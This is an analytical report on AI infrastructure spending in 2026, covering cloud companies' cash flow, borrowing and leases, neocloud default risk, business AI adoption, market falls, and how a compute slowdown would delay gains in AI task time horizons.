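Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of the four largest companies at $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The figure for the year to June was $151 billion, so another fall of that size over the next quarter would turn it negative.

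Part of Alphabet's shortfall was temporary. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that changes in short-term items, such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and stocks of unsold goods, reduced Alphabet's operating cash flow by $21 billion compared with a year earlier. But over the first nine months of 2026, capital spending still exceeded operating cash flow by about $5 billion, even though operating cash flow grew by 13%.

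Microsoft looks safer partly because it leases more. In the third quarter it paid cash for only $39.4 billion of its $45.2 billion in capital spending. Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive for the financial year ending in June 2027.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit in the same quarter because depreciation was only $8.4 billion, about a sixth of its capital spending. The rest of that spending will be deducted from profits over the coming years, whether or not the equipment earns enough to cover it.

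### Bonds, shares and leases

The hyperscalers used to fund almost all their capital spending themselves. FactSet reports that new debt equalled 9% of capital spending in their 2024 financial years and 32% over the 12 months to mid-2026, when their total debt reached about $700 billion. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that the five companies had already raised $255 billion that year by selling bonds and shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

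Most of the large cloud companies can afford to borrow more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each owe about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Many older industrial companies owe several times their annual earnings on the same measure.

Alphabet has also sold new shares. It never has to repay the money, but existing shareholders are left with a smaller part of the company. In June 2026 it announced plans to raise $84.75 billion this way. FactSet notes that nearly half was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, leaving about $45 billion for AI and other purposes. In the third quarter Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, together more than four times its cash shortfall. It needed some of that money for the fourth quarter, when its plan requires capital spending of at least $63 billion.

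Oracle has much less room to borrow. Its debt is higher relative to its earnings, and in July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to one step above junk, citing rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Many funds may not hold junk-rated bonds. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its 2026 financial year.

Leases are less visible than bonds. An outside developer builds a data centre, usually with money from private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank or the bond market. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the developer uses the rent to repay its lenders. FactSet estimates that the five hyperscalers had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that did not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets.

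Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas work in a similar way. Fitzgerald reports that they should cost about $41 billion. Meta will invest 20% of that, or about $8 billion, and other investors provide the remaining $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent on the two sites in 2028 and 2029.

Leases let a company expand without paying for the whole building at the start, but it owes the rent even if it no longer needs the space. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years that begin over the next few years, and their total cost is almost three times its planned capital spending for its 2027 financial year. Its main contract with OpenAI lasts about five years. If OpenAI didn't renew, Oracle would have to find other customers to use the space for the remaining decade or more of the leases.

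### Neoclouds and the Bank of England's warning

Neoclouds face the same risk without a large older business to support them. Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its owners' money and a five-year loan of $8 billion. The interest rate is 8.5%, which is what Anthropic's lenders charged on the part of their loan that Broadcom didn't guarantee. The neocloud pays about $2 billion a year on the loan and $1 billion in running costs. If customers pay $3.5 billion a year in rent, the owners keep roughly $0.5 billion. If rents fall by 20%, the neocloud is more than $0.2 billion a year short and may default. A cloud company that had bought the same chips with its own profits would still have $1.8 billion a year left after running costs.

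A long contract protects a neocloud's lenders against falling rents only as long as the customer can pay. Many neoclouds rent capacity to the same few labs and hyperscalers, so if one large customer couldn't pay, several neoclouds could default on their debts. Their lenders would then sell or rent out the chips for whatever they could get, which would push down the rents other providers could charge. Bankrupt telecoms carriers pushed down their competitors' prices in much the same way after 2000.

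In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

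The Bank was not predicting a crash. Even a large fall in share prices need not make anyone insolvent, but a company that misses a loan payment can pass its losses on to pension funds, insurers and banks. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the effects could reach far beyond Silicon Valley if the AI investments fail. Heavy borrowing by technology companies could also make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money.

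### How many businesses use AI

The cloud companies need far more revenue from businesses, most of which still make little use of AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late April 2026, 19.8% had used it and 23.0% expected to within six months. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put the share of firms using AI at a quarter in December, so firms adopted it slightly faster than they had expected.

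The longer trend is harder to read because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. Until then it had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and 10% said yes in October. It now asks about AI use in any business function, including tasks such as writing advertisements, so part of the increase from 10% to later figures comes from the new question rather than from growth in use.

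Larger firms use AI more. In March 2026, 35.3% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it. Yu and colleagues examined how deeply the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index use AI. They collected passages about AI from the companies' annual reports and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances. In 2022, 5% had scored 4 or 5. Two thirds of the most advanced users were technology companies.

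The companies that used AI most had higher profit margins, but not higher revenue per employee. The study does not show that AI caused the higher profits, since successful companies may be quicker to adopt it. Companies are also cautious in their annual reports, because they can get into legal trouble for exaggerating. The 2025 reports cover little of the period after coding agents became popular.

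Surveys of workers and managers also find that AI use is widespread but often limited. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

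Companies spend unevenly on AI. Optimists overlook this when they read these figures as showing how many customers are still to come, and so do pessimists who read them as a sign that most businesses have not found much worth paying for. Amazon reports that the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they had a year earlier. The number of firms using AI grew far more slowly over that period, so most of the new demand must have come from existing users doing more. Their growing use can fill data centres quickly, but they can also cut their spending much faster than the cloud companies can get out of a 15-year lease.

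## What companies did when AI share prices fell

Meta's shares collapsed in 2022, and in 2023 it spent almost a quarter less on capital projects than it had planned. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a record fall in Nvidia's shares, but the large cloud companies then spent more than planned. AI shares fell again in the autumn of 2026. By early December analysts had cut their forecasts for some companies, especially neoclouds, but the companies had announced hardly any cuts.

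| Episode | Fall in shares | Spending plan before | Spending plan after | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022–23 | 77% in 14 months | $34–39 billion for 2023 | $27–29 billion | $28 billion in 2023, $39 billion in 2024 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Nvidia: 17% in a day | Meta: $60–65 billion for 2025 | Unchanged, later raised | Meta: $72 billion in 2025 |
| Four largest cloud companies, autumn 2026 | Nasdaq: nearly 12% in a month | Over $640 billion for 2026 (January) | $720–740 billion (late October) | Not yet known |
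| CoreWeave, autumn 2026 | At least half in a month | $35–39 billion for 2026 | $37–39 billion (10 November) | Not yet known |

### Meta in 2022 and 2023

Meta's advertising business suffered because Apple had made it harder to track iPhone users and TikTok was drawing people away. From the second quarter of 2022, Meta's revenue was lower than a year earlier for three quarters in a row. Between September 2021 and late October 2022, its shares lost two thirds of their value. Meta then announced that it would raise capital spending in 2023, almost entirely to add AI capacity, and the shares fell by another quarter in one day.

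Meta's earnings releases and other announcements show how the plan for 2023 shrank.

| Date | Planned capital spending for 2023 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2022 | 34–39 |
| 9 November 2022 | 34–37 |
| 1 February 2023 | 30–33 |
| 26 July 2023 | 27–30 |
| 25 October 2023 | 27–29 |
| Actual | 28 |

In February Meta said its spending cut came from building less while it switched to a new data-centre design that could handle both AI and other work. In July it attributed the cut to savings on non-AI servers and to late projects and deliveries, which had delayed some spending until 2024.

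Meta still had money when it cut its capital spending plan. In 2022 it spent about $28 billion buying back its own shares, nearly as much as it spent on capital projects. But its shareholders were unhappy. Two days before the October results, the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter urging Meta to reduce annual capital spending from $30 billion to $25 billion. Zuckerberg could have ignored the letter because he controlled most of the votes. In February 2023 he lowered the plan and Meta announced more share buybacks, and the shares rose 23% in a day.

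It is hard to say how much the share price mattered, because falling revenue was a good reason to cut anyway. The other large cloud companies offer a rough comparison. Over 2022 Microsoft's shares fell by 28%, Alphabet's by 39%, Amazon's by 50% and Meta's by 64%. The next year Microsoft raised its capital spending by almost half, Alphabet's barely changed, Amazon cut its spending by 17% and Meta by 12%. The two companies whose shares fell most were the two that cut, but they also had the clearest business reasons to do so. Amazon, for example, had built too many warehouses during the pandemic and made most of its cut in warehouses and delivery.

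### DeepSeek and Nvidia in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. On many tests it did about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many investors compared it with the billions that American labs were spending.

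If labs could train and run good models so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by about $590 billion, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company.

The cloud companies announced their plans for the year at about the same time. Microsoft's figures are for the 12 months to June 2025, and its plan covered only AI data centres, so the comparison for Microsoft is less exact than the others.

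| Company | Plan ($ billion) | When announced | Actual spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 80 | 3 January | 88 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 24 January, repeated on 29 January | 72 |
| Alphabet | about 75 | 4 February | 91 |
| Amazon | about 100 | 6 February | 128 |

Alphabet's plan was well above the roughly $60 billion analysts had expected before DeepSeek's release. In February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity, but Microsoft kept to its overall plan. Nvidia's shares had returned to their earlier level by June.

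### Would cheaper AI need more chips?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the fall by citing the Jevons paradox. He expected people to use more AI as it became more efficient. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheap steam power had so many new uses.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly customers respond to price, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand. Suppose that the price of a task falls in proportion to the compute it needs, $c$. If the elasticity is $\varepsilon$, the number of tasks is proportional to $c^{-\varepsilon}$, and total compute $C$ is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute each one needs:

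$$C \propto c^{-\varepsilon} \times c = c^{1-\varepsilon}$$

When tasks need less compute, total compute use rises only if the elasticity is above 1. The table shows what happens when the compute needed for a task falls by 90%.

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 68% less |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

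In an essay that week, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the separate argument that training had been getting cheaper for years and that labs had put the savings into better models because those were worth so much. On this view, labs would keep buying chips for research even if customers barely responded to lower prices.

Later spending is strong evidence against the fear that DeepSeek had made large computing budgets pointless. The four companies' capital spending rose by about two thirds in 2025. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $75.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, the first of its 2027 financial year. That was about twice the $35.6 billion it earned in the quarter when DeepSeek released R1.

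But these capital spending figures don't show that cheaper AI caused the increase. Companies had decided on much of the spending before R1 came out. Models also improved a great deal during 2025, and coding agents gave customers new reasons to use them, so demand might have grown even at the old prices. A better test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model and measure how much more customers use it. If a lab could run the same model with 80% less compute and passed on the whole saving, it would need more chips only if customers used more than five times as many tokens.

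### The falls of October and November 2026

In July 2026 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows large chip companies, was almost 18% below its June peak, although it had still more than doubled in a year (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). The Nasdaq recovered to a record on 6 October, but the next week shares in data-centre and cloud companies slid after the bank Barclays issued a downgrade (Kobie, 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). Meanwhile, Gartner warned that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending was at risk of write-downs, which are reductions in the recorded value of assets (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*).

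At the end of October investors reacted badly to the cloud companies' results. Alphabet fell 12% on 29 October, its worst day since it went public in 2004. The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to the size of the cloud companies' spending plans. Other causes were weak retail sales at Amazon and weaker search advertising at Alphabet, according to an analyst cited in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026). Intel fell by as much as 30% after a poor sales forecast, partly because AI data centres' demand for memory chips had made personal computers more expensive.

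Share prices fell on 5 November because the Democrats had just won control of Congress and many governorships, and investors feared that new governors would pause data-centre construction, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). The Nasdaq fell 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its record. The table gives that day's losses, as reported in The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

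| Group | Falls on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Chip companies | Nvidia 9%, AMD 17%, Philadelphia index 12% |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave 10%, Nebius 15% |
| Data-centre operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each more than 14% |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon 2.2%, Alphabet 2.2%, Microsoft 3.6% |

Investors evidently distinguished between AI companies. A pause in construction would hurt chipmakers, whose sales depend on new data centres, and neoclouds that have promised capacity they don't yet have. A hyperscaler would also lose some growth, but capacity would become scarcer, so its existing data centres could earn higher rents.

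The Philadelphia index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

### What the hyperscalers, neoclouds and labs did next

The hyperscalers announced higher spending plans for 2026 in late October, but these were among the causes of the fall, not a response to it. Most of these companies won't give investors new figures until late January 2027, so for now the best evidence of how they responded is that they were still raising money. In the last week of October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). That week, the market analyst Ed Yardeni told clients he expected hyperscalers to keep spending, but that neoclouds might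 have to pull back because their borrowing costs had soared.

By 5 November CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value in a month. The price of credit default swaps on CoreWeave's debt, which insure against a default, also reached a record that day. Insuring $10 million of the debt cost about $1.27 million a year. If lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a seller would break even at a default risk of about 21% a year. Investors probably thought the risk was lower, because sellers also want to be paid for taking on the risk.

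CoreWeave still raised the bottom of its range for 2026 capital spending on 10 November, from $35 billion to $37 billion, because it would deliver equipment to customers sooner than expected, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Interest cost it $846 million in the third quarter, about four times its operating income.

CoreWeave changed how it expected to fund its spending. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes its finance chief saying that at current yields the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets if a borrower fails. CoreWeave instead planned a loan tied to its customers' contracts, at 7 to 7.5% interest, about half what its riskier bonds were paying. Borrowing $10 billion at the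 lower rate would save it more than $700 million a year. It also expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. On 7 December the trading firm Jane Street agreed to buy another $3 billion of CoreWeave's shares, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

Nebius also expected to spend more. The Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026) reports that on 12 November the company forecast capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 to $45 billion in 2027, an increase of at least 48%.

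OpenAI said within days of the fall that it would press ahead with its data centres, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). It had little reason to say anything else while it was trying to raise money, and it had already had to lower the target for its funding round. On 5 November some analysts wondered whether Anthropic would postpone its share sale, but two weeks later Anthropic completed the sale at a price above the expected range.

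### Why analysts cut their forecasts

The largest cut came from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence in early December. It lowered its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, CFi.CN (2026) reports. It cut its forecasts for hyperscalers much less, by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon.

The new neocloud forecast is mainly for a smaller expansion. It still averages $189 billion a year, almost three times what CoreWeave and Nebius together plan to spend in 2026.

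Bloomberg Intelligence blamed expensive finance, difficulty getting permits and slow construction. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site summarising a *Taipei Times* report, adds high interest rates on US government bonds and a weaker credit market, and partly attributes the hyperscaler cuts to tighter data-centre policy after the elections. Demand was not one of the main reasons, but the analyst Mandeep Singh listed accelerating demand among the conditions that had favoured expansion until mid-2026, and said nearly all of them had since weakened.

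Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, also reported in November that analysts were trimming their AI spending forecasts while companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years. This makes sense if finance and building sites are scarce, though many of those customers are labs that need investors' money to pay.

Governments have also made it harder to build and finance data centres. In July New York became the first state to halt construction of large new ones, for one year. After the November elections, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible pauses put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Oxford Economics thought a nationwide pause unlikely, which leaves most of these decisions to states and local authorities. A new American rule on AI chips has also made it harder for some neoclouds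 to borrow, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies using advanced chips through data centres in places such as Southeast Asia, so lenders have become wary of neoclouds with Chinese customers.

Delays of this kind may only postpone spending. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its capital spending forecast for that year by about 40%, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, because an outside developer was late (Fortune, 2025). The customer agreed to wait, and CoreWeave now expects to spend almost three times as much in 2026. It is more serious when a neocloud can't get a loan, because the capacity may never be built unless a richer company takes over the project.

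Well before share prices fell in the autumn, forecasters expected spending growth to slow. In July UBS predicted that hyperscalers' capital spending would rise 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028. Bloomberg Intelligence now expects growth for hyperscalers and neoclouds together to slow from about 40% in 2027 to less than 10% in 2028. The fall in share prices is therefore not the only cause of the expected slowdown. The slowdown is also uncertain, because UBS expected $673 billion of spending in 2026 and the companies have since raised their plans well above that.

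Slower expected growth alone could explain a large fall in chip shares. Suppose investors had expected chip sales to grow 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028, and now expect 40% followed by 8%. Their forecast for 2028 sales drops by 23%, close to the fall in the chip index over October and November, even though they still expect sales to rise in both years. This is the accelerator effect applied to investors' forecasts, and it means chip shares can fall by a quarter without investors expecting capital spending to fall.

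### How often steep rises end in crashes

*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, is the research on steep rises that Wang and Chen cite. It identifies 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and also beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases (53%), the shares then crashed, which the researchers defined as falling by at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

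The risk of a crash rose with the size of the increase. About 20% of industries crashed after gains of 50 percentage points over the market, and about 80% did after gains of 150 points. But shares in the other industries often kept rising, so average returns were not unusually low. Even in industries that crashed, shares typically rose another 30% before the peak, so an investor who sold at the first warning would often have missed further gains.

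Chip shares probably came close to this definition in 2026. By Masoni's figures, they more than doubled in a year, while the S&P 500, with each company weighted equally, rose 11%. Roughly even odds of a crash would therefore be a sensible starting estimate. A 25% fall in two months would not yet count as a crash.

With only 40 cases, the margin of error is wide. If the cases were independent, the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 37% and 68%. They weren't fully independent, because several industries often boomed at once. Some features of a rise also helped to predict a crash, including heavy issues of new shares, which is worrying because Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic have all sold or planned to sell very large amounts of stock this year. The study counts falls in share prices, so its 53% is not the probability that companies will stop building data centres.

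### Whether share prices affect investment

In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Malcolm Baker, Jeremy Stein and Jeffrey Wurgler tested whether share prices affect investment more at companies that have to sell shares to fund their investment. They used about 52,000 yearly observations of American companies from 1980 to 1999. They ranked the companies by how much each seemed to depend on issuing shares. Those with little cash, weak cash flow, low dividends and heavy debts ranked highest.

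Investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices in the most dependent fifth of companies as in the least dependent fifth. If a fall in share prices led a company in the least dependent fifth to cut investment by 2%, the same fall would lead a similar company in the most dependent fifth to cut it by nearly 6%.

Investment and share prices both rise when a company's prospects improve, so they would move together even if managers ignored the market. The much stronger link among companies that need to sell shares suggests that the cost of raising money matters too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because those companies differ in other ways, and later researchers have questioned whether the index is a good measure of how hard it is for a company to raise money.

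CoreWeave raised its 2026 plan after its shares halved, so it has not so far behaved like the companies in the top group, which it resembles in its losses and its $46.9 billion of debt. But it had ordered most of that year's equipment long before, much as railway companies in 1846 were building lines that investors had backed at the peak. Its plans for 2027 and 2028, the years for which Bloomberg Intelligence has cut its forecasts, will be a better test.

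Hyperscalers used to belong in the bottom group, but some are moving up. Meta plans to raise $95 billion, equal to about two thirds of its capital spending for 2026. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise that much by issuing new shares equal to about 6% of its existing ones, or about 13% if its share price halves first. In 2022, Meta was buying back its own shares, so the collapse in their price made them cheaper.

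## How far a fall in spending would delay AI capabilities

By early December 2026 the cloud companies had announced hardly any cuts, so nobody has yet seen how a fall in AI spending affects AI progress. The most careful estimate is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which concludes that if the compute a lab uses for research grows half as fast, its AI also improves half as fast. The resulting delay could range from a few months to many years, depending on how long the slump lasts and how far off a capability was when the slump began.

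### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

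From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

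### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations. In the first, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the lab's algorithms $A$:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

If $A$ doubles, the lab can train an equally good AI with half the compute. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how algorithms improve:

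$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $E$ is experimental compute, which researchers use to test new methods. A higher $\lambda$ means extra experiments help more, and a higher $\beta$ means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

Let $g$ stand for a growth rate, with a subscript for the thing that is growing. Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives

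$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%.

The growth rate of algorithms comes from dividing the second equation by $A$, which makes $g_A$ proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. While the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, algorithmic progress speeds up. While the bottom grows faster, progress slows down. It settles where the two grow at the same rate, so that $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, then

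$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that $\gamma$ is constant, which would make horizon growth proportional to compute growth.

They put $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. With unchanged algorithms, ten times the training compute would multiply the horizon by 2.8. If a lab's experimental compute also grew tenfold, better algorithms would eventually raise that multiple to about 7.7.

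The horizon's new doubling time is the old one multiplied by the logarithm of the old yearly growth factor for compute and divided by the logarithm of the new one. If compute growth falls from 2.2 times a year to 1.5, the natural logarithms are 0.79 and 0.41, so a seven-month doubling time lengthens to about 14 months. The horizon then grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

It matters whether such figures describe compute or money. If spending growth fell from 2.2 to 1.5 times a year while each dollar bought 30% more computing every year, compute growth would fall from about 2.9 to just under 2 times a year. The doubling time for compute would rise only to just over 12 months.

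### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that, within a family of AI models trained with the same algorithms at different sizes, the horizon rises with training compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in every family. They tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They mostly inferred the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

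A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. Meta had trained its large Llama models on the same text as its small ones, so the large models had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

The fit is good over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but it comes from 30 data points and only two families. Other theories could also produce a constant slope. The line flattens slightly at the top, which may mean that extra compute adds less capability as AI improves. In that case, a slowdown would cause longer delays. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay in reaching one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

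Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons up to 2025 may have required unusually little compute, so a forecast that relies on it could be too optimistic about longer tasks.

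### How long the delays would be

To estimate delays, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that the slower growth of 2029–30 would continue indefinitely.

| Capability | Delay compared with the earlier trend |
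|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder capabilities are delayed longer because AI is further from reaching them when growth slows. However, this forecast assumes a permanent slowdown, and busts usually end. The next table uses invented dates to show how much that assumption matters. Horizon growth halves at the end of 2027, then either stays at that rate or returns to the old one after three years.

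| When the old trend would have reached the capability | Delay if growth stays halved | Delay if growth recovers after three years |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | None | None |
| End of 2028 | 1 year | 1 year |
| End of 2029 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| End of 2032 | 5 years | 1.5 years |

If a slump in spending halved the pace of AI progress for three years, it would delay capabilities by at most a year and a half. The delay would be shorter if labs later made up for lost time by buying compute faster than before.

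### What happened to compute and horizons in 2026

The compute side of the model has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold a year, close to the 3.8-fold or so that the formula above requires for a seven-month doubling time. OpenAI's plan to triple its spending in 2026 implied roughly fourfold growth again, once better chips are included.

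Horizons have been growing faster, but compute growth has not sped up. A doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year, so something else must be contributing, unless the new measurements are badly off. One possible explanation is that labs moved more of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards for successful attempts. The boost from that shift would fade once reinforcement learning takes up much of the compute budget.

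Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier stage of training seems to have started improving faster too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models, before any later training, predicted code they had not seen. The models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Only a few of the 13 models date from the faster period, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

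This makes the likely delays much shorter. A working month is a little over four working weeks, so AI that can already do one-week tasks needs its time horizon to double about twice more to do one-month tasks. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in the spring of 2027, about two years sooner than Whitfill and colleagues expected even without a slowdown. If the rate of horizon growth had halved in September 2026, AI would still get there around the end of 2027, a delay of about seven months instead of four years.

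The length of AI time horizons is less certain than how fast they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed how METR times its human testers, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

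AI may be much further behind on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, which is 18 months at 3.6 months each, or three years at half that speed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations, which would lengthen both estimates. A slump in spending would therefore probably delay AI's usefulness in ordinary research by more than METR's tasks suggest.

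A slowdown may also come without a bust. If OpenAI spent $50 billion on compute in 2026 and then raised spending at a steady rate to reach its planned total of $600 billion through 2030, its spending would grow about 45% a year. With better chips, its compute would grow about 1.9-fold a year, and horizon growth would fall by slightly more than half. OpenAI may raise its plans again.

### Flat spending still adds chips

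The stock of compute responds slowly to a change in spending because companies keep the chips they already have. Epoch AI expected the world's stock to roughly triple again in 2026. If it does, about two thirds of the capacity at the end of the year will be less than a year old.

The table sets that stock at 100. It assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year and that no chips wear out.

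| End of year | Stock if spending stays flat | Growth | Stock if spending halves | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 2027 | 187 | 87% | 143 | 43% |
| 2028 | 299 | 60% | 200 | 39% |
| 2029 | 446 | 49% | 273 | 37% |

Even if chips stopped improving, flat spending would triple the stock of AI computing power by the end of 2029, compared with 27-fold growth at the earlier pace. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the speed of AI progress depends on how fast computing power grows. If growth fell from threefold a year to the 60% of 2028, the length of tasks AI can complete would take 2.3 times as long to double.

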